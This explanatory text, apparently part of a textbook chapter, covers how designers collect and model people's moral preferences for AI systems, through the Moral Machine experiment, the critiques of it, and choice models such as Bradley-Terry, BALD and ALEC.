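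When factors are combined at random, each answer provides information about every factor. If 180 people judge one situation each, only about ten see any particular situation, but about 60 see each of the three medicines. Because the other factors also vary at random, the designer can compare these three groups directly.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly as features are added, so designers often show only a selected subset, known as a fractional factorial design. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) used software to pick 28 of the 144 possible combinations of six crash features. A well-chosen subset still shows the effect of each feature, but it may not show whether one feature matters more when another is present.

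The method is also used outside emergencies. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* reports an experiment with paired profiles in which people chose between a more accurate algorithm and one that was less accurate but had more equal effects across groups.

### The Moral Machine's screen

The best-known factorial design in AI ethics is the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues opened in June 2016 and described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). In its main mode, called Judge, each screen shows two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. In one the car stays on course and in the other it swerves, and each outcome kills different characters. In one dilemma, staying on course kills a female doctor who is crossing against the signal, while swerving kills a male doctor who is crossing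 with it. The user answers "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture, and cannot decline to choose.

A button under each picture opens a description in words. The program randomizes which outcome appears on the left, and plays a short animation between dilemmas so users can clear their minds. A session has 13 dilemmas, though users can leave early or start another session. At the end, the site shows users which character they spared most, which they sacrificed most, and how much each factor mattered in their choices compared with the average user. They can share this summary with friends, which may have helped the site spread. They can also fill in a survey about themselves.

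The site has three modes besides Judge mode, which is the only source of the published results. In Design mode, users build their own dilemmas, including ones in which a character is injured or their fate is unknown. Browse mode shows the dilemmas other users have built, and Classic mode presents three traditional trolley problems in sepia.

### How the program builds a dilemma

Situations in the Moral Machine vary by nine factors. Six concern the characters: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether that group is inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The program uses 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, a criminal, an executive, an athlete, a dog and a cat.

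The program randomizes characters within rules, because if it drew them all at random, the two groups in most dilemmas would differ in several ways at once. For a gender dilemma, it draws between one and five female characters and puts the male counterpart of each on the other side. For example, one side might have a girl and a female doctor, and the other a boy and a male doctor. The groups differ in gender but not in age, occupation or number. For an age dilemma, it matches each character with an older one of the same gender. For a dilemma about numbers, it gives both sides the same characters and then adds more to one side.

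There are seven pairs of female and male characters. Drawing one to five pairs, with repeats allowed, gives 7 + 28 + 84 + 210 + 462 = 791 gender dilemmas. Counting all six character factors in the same way gives 1,421,927 dilemmas. Each has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions, with two options for staying or swerving, three for the position of the groups and three for the crossing signals, so the total is 25,594,686. A session contains two dilemmas on each character factor and one with entirely random characters, in random order.

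Awad and colleagues also excluded cases that made no sense. Passengers cannot cross the road illegally, so crossing signals apply only to pedestrians. Every dilemma is a choice between staying on course and swerving, because a car that does nothing can have only one outcome. No dilemma is a choice between two groups of passengers, since that would require a second car.

### The average marginal component effect

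Awad and colleagues summarize the answers with the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE). This is the average change in the probability of an answer when one factor moves from one level to another, taken over the combinations of the other factors. For the home assistant, the effect of insulin compared with a painkiller is

AMCE = Σᵣ *P*(*r*) × [*P*(yes | insulin, *r*) − *P*(yes | painkiller, *r*)],

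where "yes" means that the respondent would have the assistant report the missed dose, *r* stands for a combination of the other factors, and *P*(*r*) is the weight given to that combination. The invented figures below leave out the blood-pressure drug and the earlier missed doses.

| Household and person informed | "Yes" for painkiller | "Yes" for insulin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives alone, doctor informed | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
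| Lives with son, doctor informed | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Lives with son, son informed | 40% | 80% | 40 points |

If the three rows have equal weight, the AMCE of insulin is (60 + 50 + 40) / 3 = 50 percentage points. If patients who live alone make up 80 per cent of the cases and the other two rows 10 per cent each, it is 57 points, even though nobody's opinion has changed. A designer should therefore choose weights that match the mix of homes where the assistant will work, or report the rows separately.

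The impossible combination can also distort comparisons between averages. Among patients who live with their son, approval is 15 points higher for reports to the son than for reports to the doctor. The overall averages, 60 per cent for the son and 52.5 per cent for the doctor, differ by only 7.5 points because the doctor's figure includes patients who live alone, for whom people approve of reports more readily. Awad and colleagues handled their own impossible cases by comparing passengers with pedestrians only where there were no crossing signals, and legal with illegal crossing only among pedestrians.

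In a forced choice, sparing one group means the other dies, so the AMCE is easy to convert into how often users spared each group. The Moral Machine's effect for age is 0.49, meaning that users spared the younger group about 74.5 per cent of the time and the older group 25.5 per cent. An effect of zero could mean either that nobody cares about the factor or that half the users always favour one side and half the other.

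The choice of dilemmas also affects how the factors rank. In the data behind the main results, the dilemmas always set men against women and humans against pets. Awad and colleagues expect that including an equal share of dilemmas between similar groups would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, leave the effect of number unchanged, and increase the effects of swerving, position and legality. The ranking is therefore partly a product of the design, which makes it unsuitable as a list of priorities to program into a car.

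### What 39.61 million decisions showed

Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Users most strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for women, fit people, people of higher status and pedestrians, and a slight preference (0.06) for letting the car stay on course. When a character appeared alone, users spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult man or woman, and a cat 16 points less often. They spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often, and the criminal less often than the dog.

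The site's users chose to visit it, and most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To see how much this mattered, Awad and colleagues sorted the American users who had filled in the survey into 300 groups by age, gender, income and education, then weighted the groups to match census data. Twenty groups had no users, but they made up less than 4 per cent of the population. The effects hardly changed, apart from the preference for pedestrians. This suggests that the imbalance in age and gender mattered little, but, as the paper notes, weighting cannot correct for whatever makes a person visit such a site. Older women who visit it, for example, may differ from other women of their age. Awad and colleagues did not repeat the analysis for other countries.

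A clustering program sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 users into three groups according to their nine effects. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some territories once under French leadership. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women and for fit people. The clusters stayed the same when the analysis included only people who had relied on the pictures, so they probably did not result from translation of the descriptions.

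Some differences between countries correlate with their economic conditions and rule of law. Users in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more (a correlation of 0.41). Users in richer countries and in those with a stronger rule of law were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally (correlations of about 0.3). Awad and colleagues see such patterns as evidence that the data are sound despite the self-selected sample. The patterns do suggest that the answers are more than noise, but if the site attracted young, well-educated men everywhere, every national figure could be biased in the same direction even though countries still differed in plausible ways.

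### Certain deaths, failed brakes and status labels

In the Moral Machine's scenarios, it is certain who is in front of the car and who will die. Awad and colleagues call this certainty technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Uncertainty may reverse a preference as well as weaken it. For example, a patient may want her doctor told when she has definitely missed her insulin, but refuse such reports if one alert in five is false. A tool for the home assistant could include the sensor's error rate as a factor, though this would increase the number of combinations.

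Critics also object to the premise of these dilemmas. *Machine Ethics* cites the argument that the problem for self-driving cars is how to avoid killing, rather than whom to kill. Moral Machine users cannot make the car slow down before the crossing, though almost everyone would probably prefer that. Awad and colleagues reply that society should agree on a rule beforehand, however rare the dilemmas are. That is a reason to ask about them, but the answers still don't show how a car should drive in ordinary traffic. A stylized crash can show that people give weight to age, but not how fast a car should go near a school. More recent research, including *Goodness behind a wheel*, has studied moral judgement in realistic traffic simulations.

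The labels for social status have a different weakness. A car cannot see that a pedestrian is an executive, and few people would want it to. Awad and colleagues write that they do not endorse valuing some people above others, and that the labels concern how society perceives the characters. Researchers studying prejudice have good reason to include such labels, but the labels are awkward for designers because the results look like instructions. Germany does not allow such instructions. Its ethics commission rejected distinctions based on personal features in 2017, and its later law on autonomous driving prohibits a car in an unavoidable crash from taking personal characteristics into account. As the paper *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* points out, the law does not define these characteristics, so it is unclear whether crossing on red counts as one.

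*Machine Ethics* goes further and argues that imitating the majority is not ethics, since nobody would teach children that way. This counts against systems that turn people's answers directly into decisions, such as the voting rules that researchers, including members of the Moral Machine team, have fitted to data from the Moral Machine experiment. It counts less against the experiment itself, because Awad and colleagues say in their paper that public preferences should not necessarily decide policy. They want policymakers to know, for example, that a rule against favouring children will need explaining.

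### No option to treat people equally

An interface that makes users choose between saving men and saving women doesn't let them say that a car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the missing option matters. They asked 1,129 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars, for instance to kill men and save women or the reverse. Another 1,223 people got the same questions with an added option to treat both groups equally. Of the people who had to pick a gender, 87.7 per cent saved women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so. About 80 per cent chose equal treatment when the question was whether to save children or elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

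Perhaps people liked the extra option because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. To test this, Bigman and Gray asked 843 other Americans about a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. A further 993 people chose between a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, and one that also considered age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9 per cent of the votes.

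In their reply, Awad and colleagues (2020) agree that the method affects the result, but argue that wording explains part of it. Support for the equality option fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions between Bigman and Gray's two wordings of it. A harsher wording, such as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", might lower it further. They add that users who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared.

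That last argument works only if nearly everyone did so. Suppose 51 per cent of users ignore age, and so spare each group half the time, while 49 per cent always spare the younger group. The younger group then survives in 74.5 per cent of dilemmas. This matches the Moral Machine's effect of 0.49, so that result could arise even if a small majority want age to play no part. People who favour equality also don't necessarily choose at random when a tool forces them to pick, as the figures for men and women show.

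Unpublished data from Awad and colleagues also bear on the dispute. After the 13 dilemmas, users could move a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning that both groups should be treated equally. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, but not for species, number, age or legality. The slider and dilemma results clearly conflicted only on social status, where users favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider.

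These data weaken Bigman and Gray's claim about age but don't refute it, because each slider started at the position the program had estimated from the user's own choices, and people tend to stay close to a starting point. The users had also just spent a session deciding between young and old. But on gender, fitness and status, the two research groups largely agree that people prefer equality when asked for a general rule. The choices show which way people lean when they must pick someone. That is useful to know, but the leaning may be a bias they would not want in a car.

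### Text, pictures and order

People take in pictures quickly but can easily misread them. On the Moral Machine, every factor had a larger effect among users who opened the written description, and Awad and colleagues conclude that their published effects may be too small. Another explanation is that careful users are more likely to open the description. To tell which explanation is right, the Moral Machine would have to show the description to a random half of users.

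Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared text with rendered scenes more directly. They ran two experiments, with 85 people and then another 93, who chose which of two obstacles a car should spare. Each participant saw some dilemmas as three-dimensional scenes from the driver's seat and others as words and simple markers on a grey background. Participants spared children about 90 per cent of the time and elderly people about 10 per cent, and this main pattern held in every format, including virtual-reality headsets. In the second experiment, however, elderly people were spared clearly more often in the rendered scenes than in the text. This may be because the word "elderly" states a person's age outright, whereas a viewer has to recognize it in a rendered figure. If so, naming a characteristic in words strengthens its effect on people's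 choices, which would also fit the Moral Machine's result. Both samples were small and young, with average ages of 23 and 21.

Order seems to matter less. The effects measured in the Moral Machine were much the same whether a dilemma came first or thirteenth, and whether a group appeared on the left or the right. They also differed little between computers, which show both outcomes at once, and phones, which show one at a time. These checks use averages over very many users, so they would not reveal people who even out the harm from one dilemma to the next if their adjustments cancel out in the average.

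### Perspective and time to think

Frank and colleagues ran seven studies on how a respondent's viewpoint and time limit affect the answer, using pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. The basic dilemma is whether to sacrifice one pedestrian or one passenger. Participants imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. In the first four studies, a timer gave them either 5 or 30 seconds to answer. The table gives some results as changes in odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 25 per cent of people sacrifice the pedestrian, doubling the odds raises the figure to 40 per cent.

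| Study | What Frank and colleagues changed | People analysed | Effect on sacrificing the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Viewpoint and time limit | 609 | 21.5% under time pressure, 36.5% with more time |
| 2 | The car kills the passenger unless it swerves | 603 | No clear change |
| 3 | A second adult passenger | 286 | Odds 1.93 times as high |
| 4 | The second passenger is a child | 308 | No clear change compared with an adult |
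| 5 | The passenger sits in the back, not the front | 302 | Odds 2.23 times as high |
| 6 | The pedestrian crosses at a red light | 608 | Odds 0.61 times as high |
| 7 | Most of these features together, in a laboratory | 128 | Odds 3.63 times as high for crossing at a red light |

People favoured whichever character they imagined being. In the laboratory, where each person made 84 decisions, participants given more time sacrificed the pedestrian in 58 per cent of cases when they imagined being the passenger, 50 per cent as an observer and 43 per cent as the pedestrian. Observers are not always neutral, however. In the six online studies, they answered much like passengers, perhaps because most participants often travelled by car. The Moral Machine doesn't assign a viewpoint, so some users may have answered as drivers and others as pedestrians. Designers of the home assistant face the same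 problem, which appeared in the focus groups on medicine reminders when people answered first as patients and then as caregivers.

People with less time protected the pedestrian more often. Frank and colleagues interpret this as a quick rule against harming someone innocent in the street, which people relax when they have time to count lives. The online studies probably exaggerate the effect. The survey software could not enforce the time limits, so Frank and colleagues removed people who took more than seven seconds under pressure or less than seven seconds without it, which excluded 198 of 807 participants in the first study. The unhurried group then included only people who had chosen to think for longer, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. In the laboratory, the software enforced the limits and everyone stayed in the analysis. Time pressure still reduced the odds of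 sacrificing the pedestrian there, but only modestly, multiplying them by 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.46 online.

Small details of a picture had surprisingly large effects. Moving the passenger to the back seat more than doubled the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian, although the car drove itself and the picture showed no steering wheel. Participants apparently held a person in the "driver's" seat partly responsible. Frank and colleagues also expected people to be harder on a pedestrian who ignored a red light, but found the opposite. They then realized that participants may have thought the light was meant for the car, an ambiguity they might have missed if the result had matched their expectation. When they drew separate lights for the car and the pedestrian in the laboratory study, the result reversed.

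### Rules for designers

Before collecting answers, a designer should ask a dozen people to describe each picture in their own words, without telling them what it is supposed to show. If someone mistakes the pedestrian's red light for the car's, the designer will notice this in their description and can fix it by redrawing the picture. Written situations need the same check, including those written by a language model. For example, "The assistant will contact her family" may make one reader think of a helpful daughter and another think of an estranged brother.

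Each situation should contain only features that the device can detect and may lawfully use, unless the purpose is to study prejudice. If the assistant's sensors are sometimes wrong, the situation should include that fact. The designer should also decide in advance how often each combination of features will appear, include some pairs of options that do not differ on a given factor, and publish these proportions with the results. Otherwise another designer cannot tell whether a factor ranked high because people cared about it or because the tool showed it often.

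Respondents have to imagine a situation, such as a missed dose, from somebody's point of view, and one option has to come first. Neither the viewpoint nor the order can be neutral, so the program should assign both at random and record them, and the designer should report results separately for each viewpoint. Most tools for designers should not use a countdown, because people who set a rule in advance have time to think. If a study needs a time limit, the software should enforce it so that nobody has to remove slow or fast respondents afterwards.

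Respondents also need a way to say that a feature should not count. For the home assistant, the option might read "treat patients the same whether or not they live alone". A random half of respondents could instead see "ignore whether a patient lives alone, even if help then comes too late for some". Support that stays high under both wordings is good evidence that people want the rule, but if it drops sharply under the second, they may have liked the idea of equal treatment without accepting that some patients would get help too late.

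## How answers become a model of what someone values

Average effects such as the Moral Machine's describe how a crowd responds to one factor at a time. To make an assistant suit one patient, a designer needs to predict what that patient would want in cases she hasn't been asked about. A choice model makes this possible by turning her answers into weights that the designer can apply to new cases.

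### From answers to weights

Tools that use pairwise comparisons often rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a score, *u*, and makes the probability of choosing option A over option B depend only on the gap between their scores:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*u*(A) − *u*(B)))].

An option's score is usually a sum of its factors, each weighted by how much the person values it. Suppose informing the doctor about a missed dose gains 1 unit of safety and loses 1 unit of privacy, compared with staying silent. A patient with a weight of 2 on safety and 1 on privacy scores informing the doctor (2 × 1) − (1 × 1) = 1 point above silence, so she chooses it with probability 0.73. If her weights are reversed, the difference is −1 and the probability is 0.27.

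The model predicts probabilities because people do not always answer the same question in the same way. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people choose consistently between gambles about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. They treat an answer as depending on a person's true scores plus random errors, which might come from inattention, a passing mood or a misread question. Assuming the errors have a Gumbel distribution gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

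The size of the weights therefore depends partly on how consistently someone answers. Doubling the patient's weights to 4 and 2 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, but the larger weights may only mean that she paid closer attention. The ratio of the weights, 2 to 1 in both cases, describes how she trades safety against privacy. Chen and Liu separate consistency from values by fixing the range of the utility scale and also estimating the size of the errors. Without this step, a larger privacy weight does not show that one patient cares more about privacy than another.

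A program fits the model by finding the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose the patient answers ten questions like the first one and informs the doctor in seven. Her answers are about 55 times as probable with weights of 2 and 1 as with weights of 1 and 2. But weights of 5 and 4 fit just as well as 2 and 1, because they also put informing the doctor one point ahead. Only a different kind of question can distinguish these two pairs, such as one that trades 1 unit of safety for 2 of privacy. Someone with weights of 2 and 1 would choose each option half the time, while someone with weights of 5 and 4 would inform the doctor only 5 per cent of the time.

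### Choosing the most informative question

Adaptive questioning automates the search for questions like that last one. It commonly ranks candidate questions by *expected information gain*, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights on average. This is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle which of two equally likely possibilities is true.

Suppose the program knows that the patient's weights on safety and privacy are either (2, 1) or (1, 2), and starts by treating both as equally likely. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer with probability *p* is

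*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The program first calculates how uncertain her answer is, using the average of the two predictions. It then subtracts the average uncertainty that would remain if her weights were known. The difference is the information gain.

| What informing the doctor changes | Chance of "inform" with (2, 1) | Chance of "inform" with (1, 2) | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if weights were known | Information gain |
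|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 1 safety, costs 1 privacy | 73% | 27% | 1.00 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Gains 3 safety, costs 3 privacy | 95% | 5% | 1.00 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Gains 1 safety, gains 1 privacy | 95% | 95% | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |

In the last two rows, both sets of weights predict the same answer, so asking the question would not help the program choose between them. The last row also shows why the program should not simply pick the question whose answer is hardest to predict. The patient's choice between two identical options is hard to predict, but it would be random and so give no information about her values.

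The best questions are those on which the possible sets of weights make confident but conflicting predictions. *Bayesian active learning by disagreement* (BALD), an algorithm that Houlsby and colleagues introduced in 2011, selects questions on this basis. A real program considers far more than two sets of weights, so it keeps a probability distribution over them and updates it after every answer. In the two-set example, if the patient informs the doctor in the first question, the probability of (2, 1) rises from 50 to 73 per cent. The same answer to the second question would instead raise it to 95 per cent, as much as three such answers to the first.

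A designer can raise the stakes only so far. Three units of privacy have to correspond to something real, such as letting the doctor, the family and the insurer all see the record. Questions with a lot at stake on both sides are also the most likely to leave people torn, and the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for an undecided answer.

### A test on COVID-19 policies

A program can also choose questions that lead to a good recommendation, even if some of the weights remain uncertain. Johnston, Vossler and colleagues tested such a method in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. The method is *robust*, meaning it prepares for the worst case. It keeps every set of weights that fits the answers so far and rates each option by the lowest score any of those sets would give it. It then recommends the option whose lowest score is highest.

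Suppose the home assistant could report every missed dose (10 units of safety, 0 of privacy), report only after two missed doses (7 and 5), or never report (0 and 10). The patient's weights for safety and privacy are unknown but add to 1. Before she answers any questions, reporting after two missed doses is the safest recommendation because it scores at least 5 whatever her weights are, while the other two could each score 0. The table shows how far one question could raise this guaranteed score, assuming she answers without error.

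| Question | Guarantee if she prefers the first option | Guarantee if she prefers the second | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every missed dose, or after two? | 6.25 | 5 | 5 |
| Every missed dose, or never? | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| After two, or never? | 5.83 | 5.83 | 5.83 |

The robust method selects the third question because it improves the guarantee whichever way she answers. If she prefers reports after two missed doses to no reports, her weight on safety must be at least 0.42, and at that weight the option scores 5.83. The full method also tolerates limited inconsistency, so one careless click doesn't rule out her true weights.

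Johnston and colleagues applied the method to rules for allocating critical-care beds. They randomly generated 25 rules that scored patients by age and days spent waiting, then simulated each rule's results with British data from April to July 2020. Combining survival rates freely instead, as in a factorial design, might have let a participant choose a combination that no actual rule could achieve.

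The opening screen asked participants to imagine working at a hospital in May 2020 and helping to decide who gets a bed. Each comparison showed two policies side by side, with the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of surviving and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. Participants could choose either policy or say they were indifferent. The team had precomputed the next question for all 29,523 possible sequences of one to nine answers, so the robust questions appeared as quickly as the random ones.

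The researchers recruited 250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept 193 after removing repeated, careless and bot-like responses. Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten chosen at random. Half answered the random ones first, and everyone solved three unrelated puzzles in between, to reduce any influence of the first ten questions on the next ten. The program recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and participants finally said which of the two they preferred.

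Of the 155 people who stated a preference, 94 chose the policy recommended after the robust questions and 61 chose the one recommended after the random questions. Johnston and colleagues describe this as a 21 per cent advantage, which is the difference of 33 people divided by 155. Another 38 people were indifferent, in some cases because both sets of questions led to the same recommendation.

This is good evidence that the choice of questions matters, because each participant judged both recommendations and the program used the same robust rule to make them. But it doesn't show that participants were recommended their favourite of the 25 policies. They also may not have studied the figures closely, since the questionnaire took 6.5 minutes on average, or about 16 seconds for each comparison or puzzle, and each comparison showed 28 numbers. About half the participants said they worked in healthcare,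 but most were under 40, and Johnston and colleagues say the intended users are healthcare stakeholders rather than the general public.

### When random questions do as well

Nobody knows participants' true weights, so Johnston and colleagues could not check them. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues used simulated respondents with known weights. They asked each respondent between 5 and 50 questions, chosen by BALD, at random, or by a simpler adaptive method that picks the pair closest to a tie under the current weights. They then fitted a weighted sum to the answers and tested it on 1,000 new comparisons.

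Both adaptive methods beat random questions when the respondents used a weighted sum, kept the same weights and made no errors. Keswani and colleagues then broke these assumptions one at a time.

| Complication | What the simulated respondents did | BALD compared with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Scored the options correctly, then made a random error | Better, even with large errors |
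| Unsettled weights | Used slightly different weights for each question | About the same in most cases |
| A change of mind | Switched to new weights partway through | Better with few factors and an early change; the same or worse with many factors and a late change |
| If-then rules | Followed a short decision tree | Slightly better with many factors; the same or worse with few |
| Interactions | Let the weight of one factor depend on another | Better only if interactions were few |
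| Missing factors | Used information that the tool left out | Advantage shrank as more factors were missing |

A change of mind makes adaptive questions less effective because they depend on earlier answers. A patient might favour safety for the first twenty questions and then realize how much she minds being watched. By then the program has ruled out most of the weights that would describe her new view and has chosen its questions to suit the old one. In the simulations with ten factors and a change after 20 or 30 questions, in many cases neither adaptive method did better than random questions. With five factors and a change after ten questions, BALD could outperform random questions again within about ten more questions.

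Slips and unsettled weights may look the same to a designer, but they affect adaptive questioning differently. If the patient only slips now and then, raising the stakes of a question makes her priorities easier to see, because the gap between the scores grows and the error does not. If her weights vary between questions, tripling the stakes triples both the gap between the scores and the effect of that variation, so the question becomes no more informative.

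Adaptive questioning has a different problem when it assumes the wrong kind of model. A program that assumes a person's values form a weighted sum looks for the questions that best separate one set of weights from another. A respondent who follows an if-then rule has no such weights, so asking her more questions can at best find the weighted sum closest to her rule.

Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies such as giving early answers less influence or allowing for interactions in the model. Most of these require the designer to know beforehand which problem to expect, and the simulations don't show how common each problem is among real people. An easy precaution is to mix some random questions in with the adaptive ones and leave their answers out when fitting the model. If the model predicts those answers badly, the designer knows something is wrong, though not which assumption has failed.

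### When to stop

Many tools ask a fixed number of questions, as Johnston and colleagues did. This makes the length of a session easy to plan, but it means asking too many questions of people whose priorities are soon clear and perhaps too few of others. An adaptive program can stop when the next question would add too little information. In the example with two possible sets of weights, the first question with three units at stake yields 0.72 bits of information. If the patient informs the doctor, a second question with the same stakes yields only 0.16 bits.

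The designer can stop asking questions once every plausible set of weights leads to the same choice of reporting rule, even if the weights are still uncertain. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) introduces a method called ALEC for cases where the user needs only the best option. Fifteen options form 105 pairs, and comparing the weaker options with one another is mostly a waste of effort. Users of ALEC judge how many times better one option is than another, which is harder than choosing between them but reveals more.

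ALEC starts with enough comparisons to link all the options, then updates the ranking after every answer. Each new question pairs the top-ranked option with the highest-ranked option it has not yet been paired with. Direct comparisons reduce uncertainty more than indirect ones. If a user has compared A with B and B with C, the estimated gap between A and C contains the errors of both answers, so its variance is twice that of a single answer. Adding a direct comparison of A and C reduces the variance to two-thirds that of a single answer.

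To decide when to stop, the program estimates the probability that each rival is better than the leader, then adds these probabilities. The total is an upper limit on the chance that the leader is the wrong choice. In Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's example with seven drinks, water leads after six comparisons and the limit is 35 per cent. Two more answers lower the limit to 5 per cent, so the program can stop after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons.

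When options are nearly tied, such a program would keep asking questions for a long time to settle a difference that hardly matters. Users can therefore set a tolerance, for example accepting any option whose priority score is at most 5 per cent below the best. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek recommend stopping when the chance of a loss above the tolerance is at most 10 per cent, or when the number of extra questions reaches twice the number of options. In their tests on simulated users with 11 or 15 options, this rule saved between 11 and 36 per cent of the extra questions that the cap allowed.

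In the noisiest simulations with 15 options, 72 per cent of runs reached the question limit without meeting the 10 per cent standard. Of the runs that stopped early, 9.5 per cent had a loss above the tolerance, close to the 10 per cent maximum. That share rose to about 17 per cent when the program started from a more optimistic assumption about the noise. An interface should therefore show the user whether it stopped because the answer was clear or because it reached the question limit.

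This work includes no tests of ALEC on real users. Because ALEC scores whole options, it could find the best of 15 reporting rules for a patient but could not predict how she would rate a sixteenth. A designer who expects to change the options later still needs weights on the factors.

### Weights for an automated vehicle

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) fitted such weights for a car. They call the result an ethical goal function, a formula the car could use to score its possible actions. It has six factors, each with four levels: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of life the victim has already lived, the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm.

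Gros and colleagues recruited 89 people on a university campus in the Netherlands, most of them students, and kept 87 after attention checks. Each participant answered 24 of 30 questions, choosing between two actions described in a table or making no choice. Participants declined to choose only 3.4 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the answers with a multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to three or more options.

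They fitted one model to critical situations, in which someone is seriously injured or killed, and another to situations with at most a minor injury. The table shows some of the weights, measured from a baseline of zero for each factor. A more negative weight makes an action less attractive.

| Feature of the action | Critical situations | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Harms someone with no responsibility for the danger | −1.90 | −0.72 |
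| Severely violates the law | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| Causes high environmental harm | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The size of the weights also depends on how consistently people answer, so comparing ratios is safer than comparing weights across a row. High environmental harm counted about a third as much as a severe legal violation when a life was at risk, but about the same when no life was at risk. This pattern is plausible, and a designer who used one set of weights for both kinds of situation would miss it.

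The individual weights are less certain than they appear in the table. Many of the estimates were so strongly correlated that the data could barely separate them, so Gros and colleagues dropped or merged several levels before testing the model's predictions. The simplified model correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between the two actions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One reason it did no better may be that participants disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single set of weights for everyone cannot capture such differences, and Gros and colleagues suggest that later models let the weights vary from person to person.

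The goal function also makes the car choose an action that risks at most a minor injury over one that risks serious injury or death, whatever the other factors are. Gros and colleagues based this rule on a pilot study in which physical harm dominated people's choices. The main experiment never offered that choice, so it did not test the rule. The rule seems reasonable when the outcomes are certain, but a real car might have to compare a tiny chance of serious injury with a near-certain minor one, and the answers don't show how it should do so.

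Follow-up questions showed that some participants would not want the car to use all of the weights. When asked which factors should never count, 23 per cent named environmental harm and 21 per cent named legality. Participants also often said that favouring younger people was ethically problematic, though age influenced their choices. Since most participants were students at one university, the weights are better evidence that the procedure works than of what society prefers.

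### Weighted sums and the rules people follow

In a weighted sum, each extra unit of a factor counts the same, but people often decide more simply. For the woman in the focus groups who wanted an alert after three missed doses in a row, the third missed dose matters a great deal and the second hardly at all.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that allow for such rules. They assume that people decide in two stages. People first edit each factor, for example by ignoring it, by noting only whether it passes a threshold, or by giving less importance to each further unit. They then combine the edited factors to compare the options. In symbols,

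*P*(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−Σᵢ [*h*ᵢ(Aᵢ) − *h*ᵢ(Bᵢ)])],

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the amounts of factor *i* in each option and *h*ᵢ is the editing rule for that factor. If every editing rule just multiplies the amount by a weight, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum. The program learns the shape of each rule from the person's answers. It can also let one factor change how the person edits the others.

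Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few assumptions about choice. For example, the order of the options should not matter, and the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C should determine the probability of choosing A over C. They acknowledge that people sometimes violate both assumptions, so the model may describe how someone would ideally decide rather than how they do decide. Like the weighted sum, the model evaluates each pair of options separately, so it leaves out priorities about a whole decision rule, such as sharing harm fairly.

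The models were tested on choices about who should get a kidney, made by 15 people in one study and 40 in another. A separate model was fitted to 70 per cent of each person's answers and used to predict the rest. The tests also included simulated respondents that followed rules people had described in interviews. One such respondent gave a patient one point each for gaining more years of life, having any dependents, and waiting more than six years, with some random noise.

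| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
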